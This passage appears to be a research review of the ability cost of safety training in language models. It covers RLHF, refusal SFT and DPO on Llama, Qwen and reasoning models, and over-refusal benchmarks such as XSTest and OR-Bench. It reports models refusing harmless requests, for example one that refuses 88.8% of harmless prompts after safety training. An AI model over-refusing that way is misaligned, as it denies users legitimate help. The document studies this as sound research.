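### Whether larger models pay less

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models for safety as well as helpfulness. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The only SFT stage was context distillation, which they regarded as close to simple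 prompting.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports average accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the small models lost a good deal of accuracy, which the paper calls a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before on zero-shot prompts and about the same on few-shot prompts. Among models already fine-tuned on Python, the same training made the small ones worse at writing functions and the larger ones better, although the feedback contained hardly any code.

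A bonus is easier to obtain when the baseline is a pretrained model, as it is here, because any training on dialogue teaches the model to answer questions. Worked examples have a similar effect, which would explain why the bonus disappeared on few-shot prompts. Bai and colleagues also point out that they collected all their feedback with 52-billion-parameter models. The replies in the data therefore resembled what the largest model would write, and may have suited the small models less well.

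InstructGPT's scores don't show the same trend. On few-shot SQuADv2, the loss after SFT shrank with size, from 12.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 8.4 at 6 billion and 3.9 at 175 billion. But after PPO without pretraining text, the largest model lost the most, 17.8 points, compared with 10.8 at 1.3 billion and 10.0 at 6 billion. It also lost the most on few-shot translation and DROP.

The choice of tests probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Five of the seven tests that Bai and colleagues averaged are multiple-choice, while OpenAI's largest losses came on tests where the model writes the answer itself. Anthropic's larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model has to recall a fact and write it down. But on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test used in both papers, OpenAI's largest PPO model got worse while Anthropic's large models improved, so other differences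 between the two training procedures must matter as well.

### How the loss builds up during training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the stricter baseline in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on ordinary conversations, and counted only the performance it lost after that. Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generated 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored the replies, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. The prompts and preferences came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

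As the reward rose, scores on French-to-English translation and on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) kept falling. The paper plots these losses but does not state their size. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined, so a developer testing it would have found an alignment bonus early in the run and could have found a tax later.

Rejection sampling is intermediate between SFT and reinforcement learning because a reward model chooses the examples, but the weights are updated by ordinary supervised training. The steady decline shows that a supervised loss can erode abilities even without an algorithm like PPO. But the examples were preferred replies on many subjects, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

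The same team tested OpenAI's repair, using up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. The repair did better on reading comprehension than averaging the weights from before and after training, but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample of pretraining text was too small. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, so even a sample four times that size is only 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining data, and it may contain few examples of some abilities.

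### Refusal training on Llama and Qwen

Sun and colleagues came closer to measuring the tax of safety SFT itself. They fully fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini. Training made three passes through the data in batches of 128, which is only about 235 weight updates. In a separate run, they used DPO, with the refusal as the preferred response and the most unsafe answer in the dataset as the rejected one. That run made a single pass, or about 78 updates.

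The first four rows of the table are safety tests. StrongReject consists of harmful requests, disguised here by two jailbreak methods. A higher score means the model gave less useful help. The other three tests measure how often the model refused. XSTest contains plainly unsafe prompts, WildChat contains toxic messages from real users, and the stereotype test contains requests involving social bias. The remaining six rows measure general ability. Of these, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions without answer options, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, HHH tests whether a model recognises the more helpful, honest and harmless reply, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on text altered to mislead models.

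| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO | Llama, before | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 63.60 | 56.59 | 97.27 | 97.66 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 65.50 | 87.00 | 87.00 | 88.50 | 83.00 | 81.00 |
| WildChat, toxic messages | 16.00 | 64.20 | 41.40 | 15.80 | 50.00 | 42.80 |
| Stereotype | 96.74 | 100.00 | 98.47 | 89.85 | 89.08 | 70.31 |
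| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.22 | 67.28 | 57.12 | 41.22 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 1.90 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.43 | 71.07 | 70.00 | 66.21 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 | 31.31 | 22.90 | 24.58 | 23.57 |
| HHH | 88.77 | 88.34 | 87.52 | 86.61 | 87.89 | 77.92 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 | 74.60 | 46.30 | 41.92 | 33.17 |

SFT made both models much harder to jailbreak, but Llama refused slightly fewer of the unsafe XSTest prompts afterwards.

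The general scores fell considerably more for instruction following and factual recall than for knowledge tested by multiple choice. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Qwen lost 7 points and Llama 10. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, Qwen lost about three quarters of its correct answers and Llama more than 60%. On the multiple-choice tests, Qwen lost 1.5 points and Llama 1.1 on MMLU, and Qwen's GPQA score didn't change.

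The paper gives no error bars, so small differences deserve little weight. Of IFEval's 541 prompts, Qwen failed 38 more after SFT and Llama failed 55 more. With 541 prompts, chance alone could easily produce a 3-point gap between two equally good models. The SFT losses are clearly larger than that, but Qwen's 1.1-point loss under DPO is not. GPQA has at most a few hundred questions, so its scores are even noisier. The paper also lists the Qwen SFT model's GPQA score as 34.18 in one place and 33.00 in another.

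The SimpleQA results are also hard to interpret because both models started with so few correct answers. Qwen answered about 144 of the 4,326 questions correctly before SFT and 34 after. Training on 10,000 refusals may make a model more likely to decline to answer, which the test doesn't count as correct.

Another run by the same team supports this reading. When they added 10,000 general-purpose examples to the safety data, Llama's SimpleQA score rose to 3.54, above the 1.90 it had before any of this training. The general examples are unlikely to have taught it hundreds of obscure facts, so the score probably depends partly on how willing a model is to give an answer. IFEval scores didn't recover in the same way. Llama's reached 58.60, and Qwen's fell further, to 53.42.

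Instruction following is plausibly vulnerable because every training example paired a request with a refusal, and a standard refusal also ignores any length or format the user asked for. A multiple-choice question demands much less, because the model only has to indicate one option. But a fixed set of answers isn't enough to protect a score, since AdvGLUE tasks also have a few set labels and Qwen lost 8 points there, more than on IFEval. Sun and colleagues did not test what caused either loss.

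These baselines were also trained only on refusals, whereas many developers would include other data. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, used mostly ordinary instructions. The results therefore probably overstate the cost of a well-mixed training set, although adding general data does not always lower the tax, since Qwen's IFEval score fell further when it was added.

### Preference training

DPO, which unlike RLHF needs no reward model, had very different results in the two models. Qwen lost little on most tests but also gained less safety, with StrongReject reaching only 63.60. Llama reached almost the same StrongReject score as under SFT, but its IFEval score fell by 26 points instead of 10. It also lost nearly 9 points on HHH and 13 on AdvGLUE, and its stereotype refusals dropped by almost 20 points.

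For Llama, DPO produced about the same resistance to jailbreaks but a much larger alignment tax. One experiment can't establish that preference training has a larger tax in general. The two runs also differed in the number of passes through the data, and the researchers didn't adjust them to reach equal safety in both models.

Many developers use SFT and DPO in turn, and Sun and colleagues tested that too. After SFT followed by DPO, the IFEval score was 51.94 for Qwen and 43.25 for Llama. DPO lowered Qwen's score by about 1 point on its own and by more than 5 points after SFT. Llama lost 26 points from DPO alone, but only 14 when DPO followed SFT. A developer therefore can't measure the tax of each stage separately and add the results.

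### Why the average gain is not the tax

Sun and colleagues summarise each method with a figure called "Avg. Gain". For Qwen under SFT it is 33.91%, which looks like a large benefit and no tax at all. The figure is the mean relative change over all ten tests:

$$\text{Avg. Gain} = \frac{100\%}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{s_i^{\text{after}} - s_i^{\text{before}}}{s_i^{\text{before}}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on test $i$. Four of the ten tests measure safety, so a gain in refusals can hide a loss of ability. Dividing by the old score also gives enormous influence to any test on which the model started low. Qwen's refusal rate on WildChat rose from 16.00% to 64.20%, a relative increase of 301%, and this one test supplies 30.1 of the 33.91 points. If the same model had scored zero on IFEval, having lost all ability to follow instructions, its average gain would still have been 25%.

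The problem appears in real data for Llama under DPO, where the average gain is 4.54% even though the model got worse on five of the six ability tests. The researchers advise reading the average alongside the individual scores, and they use it to summarise the trade-off, for which it is somewhat better suited.

Their own definition of the tax counts only general ability and gives a more useful number. The tax, averaged over the six ability tests, is as follows.

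| Model | Tax of SFT, in points | Tax of DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 9.0 |

Llama's average loss of 2.3 points combines a loss of 10 on IFEval with small gains on GPQA and HHH. A loss on SimpleQA can barely change the average, because the score starts at 1.90 and can't fall by more than that. The test closest to a product's use is a better guide than the average to how safety training will affect that product.

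### Evidence on size from the Qwen family

Sun and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment on two smaller Qwen2.5 models, which gives a limited check on the claim that the tax shrinks as models grow.

| Parameters | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 38.43 → 86.53 | 22.55 → 17.19 | 0.69 → 0.09 | 37.14 → 36.57 |
| 3 billion | 43.08 → 69.20 | 54.71 → 51.39 | 1.48 → 0.37 | 65.36 → 63.14 |
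| 7 billion | 44.83 → 90.48 | 64.33 → 57.30 | 3.33 → 0.79 | 73.50 → 72.00 |

The smallest model lost 5.4 points on IFEval, the middle one 3.3 and the largest 7.0. As a share of the original score, the smallest model lost the most, at 24%, but the largest still lost more than the middle one. The middle model, with 3 billion parameters, also gained the least safety, so its IFEval loss may be smaller partly because training changed it less. For every 10 points gained on StrongReject, the models lost 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 points on IFEval, from smallest to largest, so larger models in this range did not lose less for the same gain in safety.

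Young proposes using measurements like these to find out which part of the tax will remain at any model size. A loss that levels off as models get wider would belong to that part. The IFEval figures look more like this than like a loss that keeps shrinking, but three models are far too few to confirm it, and their safety gains were unequal.

The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues leave bigger ones to future work. The measurements described here on much larger models, at 52 and 175 billion parameters, date from 2022, come mainly from reinforcement learning, and conflict on whether size helps. None of these results is a sound basis for predicting how much performance a current frontier model would lose from refusal training.

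## The measured cost in reasoning models

Some reasoning models have lost far more performance from safety SFT than the Llama and Qwen models did. In the experiment that gave the safety tax its name, a model's average score on three reasoning tests fell by almost half after about ten minutes of training on refusals. Other teams trained similar models to refuse and measured hardly any loss. The teams differed in how they wrote their safety data, how intensively they trained and how they scored the models, and each of these choices can change the result.

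### Short and long refusals

*Safety Tax* starts from s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its developers made it from Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, by SFT on long worked solutions. Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B separately on two sets of 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, making five passes through each set. They built the first set, DirectRefusal, in which the thinking before every refusal is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" They took the second from another team's dataset, SafeChain, in which the thinking runs to several paragraphs and discusses the particular request.

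The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), GPQA and MATH-500 (competition-style problems). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a classifier.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
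| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 31 points. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. DirectRefusal also lost more accuracy for the same gain in safety, about 5 points for every 10-point drop in the harmful score, compared with 2.4 for SafeChain.

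The average gives equal weight to tests of very different sizes. AIME has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40.00 to 13.33 is a drop from 12 correct answers to 4. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, the model went from 116 correct answers to 70. The strongest evidence is the fall on MATH-500, from 458 to 244, which is far too large to be chance. The loss after SafeChain is less certain. The model lost 3 correct answers on AIME, 14 on GPQA and 21 on MATH-500. Some loss is likely because all three scores fell, but the three AIME questions account for nearly half of the 7-point drop in the average.

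*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, which shares an author with *Safety Tax*, repeated the DirectRefusal training on the same model with the same learning rate and number of passes. GPQA fell to 35.4, almost exactly as in *Safety Tax*, but MATH-500 fell only to 74.4, a loss of 18 points rather than the earlier 43. Even before safety training, the two papers' AIME scores for s1.1-32B differ by four questions. DirectRefusal training does lower reasoning scores, but the size of the loss varies even with the same model and dataset.

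Huang and colleagues trained two other reasoning models made from Qwen-32B-Instruct and tested them on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.56 to 40.40 and that of LIMO-32B from 49.49 to 34.85, so the large loss isn't peculiar to s1.1-32B. SafeChain's effects varied more. The DeepSeek model lost 1.01 points, or two questions, and its harmful score fell modestly, from 50.70 to 42.10. LIMO-32B lost 8.08 points and became no safer, with a harmful score of 29.50 before training and 30.50 after.

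### The dispute over SafeChain

These results contradict *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which reported that its dataset preserved reasoning. To build the dataset, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answer 50,000 requests five times each. They kept the requests for which a safety classifier approved all five answers, and chose one answer at random for each. They then trained two smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, R1-7B and R1-8B, on the resulting 40,000 examples. R1-7B's scores barely changed, going from 83.4% to 83.6% on MATH-500 and from 39.3% to 39.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

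Differences in the data could explain part of the disagreement. More than half of SafeChain's 40,000 requests are harmless, and their answers include normal reasoning, which trains the model to keep reasoning on harmless inputs. Huang and colleagues used only harmful requests. The SafeChain answers also came from a model closely related to the ones Jiang and colleagues trained.

The scores also depend on the decoding method. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and can leave a reasoning model stuck repeating itself. R1-8B's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% after SafeChain training, a gain of eight questions, the same number that s1.1-32B lost after training on DirectRefusal. Safety data is unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics. The starting score was unusually low. Teams that drew several random samples per question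 measured much higher scores for the model before safety training: 50.57% in *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and 47.50% in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026).

Later tests of SafeChain also disagree. Lee and colleagues trained seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on it, and the changes in average reasoning accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 2.6. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by about 20% on two mathematics tests, even though the researchers had mixed extra reasoning examples into the data. Both teams used LoRA, so the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference. SafeChain can clearly lower reasoning accuracy, but the size of the effect varies too much between studies to give a single figure.

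### Lost ability or shortened thinking

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, which contains 1,000 copies of one sentence, may have taught s1.1-32B to answer without thinking first. This is plausible partly because the model had only recently learned to think at length, from a dataset of about 1,000 worked solutions, and a similar number of counterexamples could undo that training.

Skipping its thinking is also an easy way for a reasoning model to become safer. When Jiang and colleagues forced R1-7B to begin its answer immediately, without training it, its share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. If the model already refuses when it doesn't think, training on refusals can reach a low loss by making it think less. DirectRefusal does not discourage this, because it contains no harmless problems on which thinking would help.

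The SafeChain study also tested training data that contained no thinking. Jiang and colleagues kept the 40,000 requests but replaced the answers with safe ones from GPT-3.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first. R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, and R1-8B's fell from 40.4% to 17.4%. Both models lost about 5 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that need much less thinking. Shortened thinking could explain this pattern, but the GPT-3.5 answers also differed from the originals in style and quality.

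Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They built a safety dataset with thinking in every example, then made a second version that kept the thinking in answers to harmless requests but removed it from refusals. Training on the second version instead of the first lowered the average reasoning score from 67.6% to 64.1% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 44.0% to 42.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These drops are much smaller than the one DirectRefusal caused in s1.1-32B, probably because the harmless examples showed the models when to think.

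Shortened thinking may not explain the whole loss. If safety training had only stopped s1.1-32B from thinking at length, its scores should have returned to about those of Qwen-32B-Instruct, which had never learned to think at length. They fell below that level on all three tests, by 16 points on MATH-500. An ordinary instruction-following model writes out some steps in its answer, and the safety-trained model may have stopped doing that too. It may also have refused some of the problems or lost some of its ability.

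In the 2026 refinement study, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro after training on R1-ACT, a safety dataset whose examples reason in three fixed steps. Most questions on that test have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and many of the responses can't have contained a usable answer. The model may have reached the 5,000-token limit for thinking and answer combined, refused, or used a format that the scorer didn't recognise. Before safety training it scored 28.7%, compared with 57.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, so the test may have understated its knowledge even then.

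A few small experiments would separate these explanations. Researchers could count the refusals on mathematics problems and compare the length of the model's thinking before and after safety training. They could also make the model think for longer, as Jiang and colleagues did for a different purpose, by suppressing the marker that ends the thinking and adding the word "Wait". If accuracy recovered, that would show the model had kept the ability. Researchers could also retrain the model briefly on a few worked solutions unlike the test problems, as Zheng and colleagues did with invented biographies. *Safety Tax* reports accuracy but none of these measurements, so its 31-point loss is best read as a loss of performance with an unknown mixture of causes.

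### Safety data in the model's own words

The DeepSeek model that lost only two GPQA questions after SafeChain training came from the same family as the model that wrote the data. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data may do less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself. Lee and colleagues later gave this idea a precise form. Let $p$ be the model's own distribution of responses to a request and $\alpha$ the total probability that it gives to safe responses. Let $p^{+}$ be the distribution that remains after discarding the unsafe responses and rescaling the rest. For any training distribution $r$ that contains only safe responses,

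$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

The left side measures how far the training data depart from the model. The first term on the right is unavoidable. If the model answers a harmful request safely 5% of the time, this term is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. It is zero for a harmless request that the model always answers safely. The second term is zero only if the data follow the model's own safe responses, so text from another model or a person increases it.

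The formula identifies the safe data that require the smallest change to the model's responses. It doesn't show that a larger change must damage reasoning, which has to be tested experimentally.

To test the idea, the researchers in the refinement study gave s1.1-7B the thinking and answer from each example in existing safety data and asked it to express them in its own words. If the rewritten text exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they kept the original. They then fully fine-tuned the model on either the original or the rewritten version of three datasets: DirectRefusal, R1-ACT, and STAR-1, which contains 1,000 examples of a larger model reasoning from written safety policies. Before training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

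| Dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe responses, original data | Safe responses, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, with little or no reduction in safety. It helped much less with STAR-1, and every rewritten dataset still left the model at least 9 points below its starting score.

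When a reasoning model rewrites "I should not answer this question!" 1,000 times, the results will almost certainly be longer and more varied than the original, as well as more like the model's own writing. The improvement could therefore come from restoring the reasoning, regardless of which model wrote it. The small gain on STAR-1, whose examples already contained varied reasoning, fits this explanation too. A better control would have another model rewrite the data to the same length.

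When the researchers increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they held the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments appear to include a model trained on 600 original examples, which scored 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. Results may therefore vary by more than 10 points between runs, but accuracy changed by more than 35 points in each experiment.

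In both experiments, accuracy fell as the trained model's solutions to mathematics problems became less similar to the original model's. The researchers treat this as evidence that distribution shift causes the loss of accuracy. But a model that refuses a problem or skips the working will produce text unlike the original solution and will also get the problem wrong, so the correlation would appear whatever the cause.

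Lee and colleagues had each model write its own safety training data. They put an instruction before each harmful request saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse, then recorded the model's thinking and refusal. For harmless requests, they recorded its normal responses. They removed anything a safety classifier flagged and trained the model on the rest, without the instruction. The table compares average accuracy on four reasoning tests, with eight samples per question.

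| Model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 40.62 | 39.86 | 41.69 | 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 63.98 | 60.93 | 65.02 | 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.29 | 73.93 | 74.62 | 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 77.98 | 78.68 | 78.59 | 78.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.77 | 52.87 | 53.54 | 52.20 | 57.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 69.18 | 67.64 | 69.30 | 68.19 | 69.61 |
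| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.68 | 62.94 | 64.07 | 64.51 | 67.57 |

Models trained on their own responses never lost more than 1 point, while some models trained on the other datasets lost between 3 and 5. Qwen3-8B improved with every dataset. Training on a model's own responses also gave the best overall safety score in six of the seven cases, so weaker safety training doesn't explain the smaller losses. All the losses are small compared with those in *Safety Tax*, probably in part because Lee and colleagues used LoRA with a low learning rate.

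The same team found stronger evidence for the idea by exchanging data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Copying the DeepSeek model's weaker reasoning may explain some of the loss, but probably not all of it, because the loss would leave Qwen3-1.7B at about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model's own 53.77%.

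But unfamiliar data does not always cause a loss. Lee and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable each dataset was to the model before training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 on the model's own responses and 7.35 on STAR-1. Yet training on STAR-1 left the model's reasoning score almost unchanged, at 65.02 compared with 64.87, so a developer couldn't have predicted the tax from perplexity alone.

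### Gentler training on long refusals

Zhang and colleagues trained five models that DeepSeek had distilled from its large model, DeepSeek-R1, by SFT on that model's responses. The safety data also came from DeepSeek-R1, which they instructed to look for risks while thinking and to refuse if it found a clear one. They kept 15,000 refusals, along with the thinking that led to each, and included no harmless requests.

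Reasoning accuracy hardly changed. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 93.73% to 94.93% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 95.90% to 95.70%. The paper's overall averages also include TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and every model improved on it. With TruthfulQA excluded, the average fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points for four of the five models and rose by 1.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. LiveCodeBench scores fell at all five sizes, but by no more than six of its 166 problems.

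Zhang and colleagues credit the familiar data for this result, but they also trained much less intensively than Huang and colleagues, making one pass through the data (about 117 weight updates) at one tenth the learning rate. Nobody has trained the same model on both kinds of data at both intensities, so how much each factor contributed is unknown. The experiment shows that a reasoning model can learn from refusals alone and keep nearly all of its accuracy on mathematics and science. However, after training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 88.8% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 8.4%.

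### More recent measurements

The loss persists in more recent work. *SAVeR²* proposes a reinforcement learning method and compares it with models trained on earlier safety datasets. Training on one of these datasets, STAR-1, lowered the average score for general ability, which covers mathematics, programming and knowledge, at all three model sizes tested.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Before | After STAR-1 | Loss |
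|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.94 | 43.45 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 65.50 | 61.46 | 4.0 |
| 14 billion parameters | 73.35 | 68.70 | 4.7 |

The largest model lost the most accuracy, although it also gained the least safety. Its MATH-500 score fell from 94.0% to 88.6%, or 27 problems, so the loss isn't just due to the small number of problems in AIME. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger reasoning models lose less.

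These losses are much closer to the few points that s1.1-32B lost with SafeChain than to the 31 points it lost with DirectRefusal. Losses that large appear only in full fine-tuning on particular kinds of data, such as fixed one-line thinking, and developers can avoid them. It is unknown whether a smaller tax remains in the strongest current models, because none of these SFT experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. *SAVeR²* tested the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but trained it mainly by reinforcement learning. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, but MMLU tests broad knowledge more than long reasoning.

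## Refusing harmless requests and other costs that accuracy tests miss

A model can keep its benchmark scores after safety training and still become less useful, because most accuracy tests only check whether its preferred answer is right. A multiple-choice test gives the model no chance to refuse. The score is also the same whether the model gave its chosen option a probability of 40% or 99%, though that difference affects how far people should trust the answer. A test that takes one answer per question can't show whether the model would give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers have had to measure refusals, confidence and variety separately.

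### Harmless questions that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running computer program. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts that change as few words as possible ("kill a person"), so that a model can't do well by answering everything. The researchers sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model refuses but also answers. The table gives results for the harmless questions.

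| Model tested in 2023 | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

A system prompt is an instruction that a developer puts before every conversation. Removing Meta's system prompt from Llama 2 halved its refusals without changing any weights, so a refusal rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. A low refusal rate on harmless requests is also hard to interpret without the results on harmful ones. Mistral's model refused almost no harmless requests, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones, whereas GPT-4 refused all but one of them.

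Röttger and colleagues conclude that models react too strongly to particular words. With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in an explicitly safe context, such as a video game, even though it usually recognised the context.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of these questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless requests that might still provoke a refusal. One asks how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. The test has 80,000 harmless prompts, plus 600 harmful ones as a check.

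Running 80,000 prompts is slow, so the team also selected about 1,000 hard ones that several of the largest or newest models had refused. This selection inflates the refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard set. It would refuse a far smaller share of everyday requests than even the 73%, because every prompt in the test was an attempt to provoke a refusal.

Some refusals on the hard set may also be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were really harmful, harmful prompts would make up 1.8% of those that passed the vote. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard set. Models are also especially likely to refuse these harmful prompts.

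Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most developers had therefore gained safety partly by making their models more cautious in general. But some models managed this trade-off better than others. The 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts but only 62% of the harmful ones, while the GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless prompts and were much safer. Steering can involve a similar trade-off. Goyal and Daumé (2026) found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering a model to refuse less preserved its general abilities but made it easier to jailbreak.

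### How much safety data is too much

In a 2023 experiment, Bianchi and colleagues showed that over-refusal can grow with the amount of safety data. Without any safety examples, their LLaMA-7B model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples to the 20,000 ordinary instructions made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, about 2 to 5% of the mixture, made them much less harmful.

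With 2,000 examples, or 9% of the mixture, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, which the benchmarks did not detect. In the table, BoolQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA are question-answering tests, and AlpacaEval is the percentage of instructions on which ChatGPT chose the model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
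|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

These amounts are not a general limit. The team suspected that the model became too cautious because the training data had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which fits the two-weight example. With more such requests in the mixture, it might be possible to add far more safety data without making the model too cautious.

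The wording of the safety examples also affected how the model responded to harmful requests. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased the examples as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), the model complied more often with harmful requests phrased as instructions. It had learned partly from the form of the request, which is consistent with its mistakes on harmless questions.

Preference training can also cause over-refusal if it changes the model too much. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B with several preference methods on a mixture of general and safety data. Most of the resulting models refused 0 to 2% of harmless prompts. But under PPO, false refusals rose steeply once the model's probabilities moved too far from the starting model's, so the team kept the KL divergence between the two below 6.

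### Refusal rates of deployed models

Over-refusal in commercial models has changed quickly and has sometimes increased. The table gives refusal rates on the hard set of OR-Bench for models from 2023 and 2024. Their developers have since replaced these models.

| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus, 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.8% |
| Llama | Llama-2-70B, 96.0% | Llama-3.1-70B, 3.0% |
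| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 version, 57.4% | 2024 version, 12.7% |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 88.0% |

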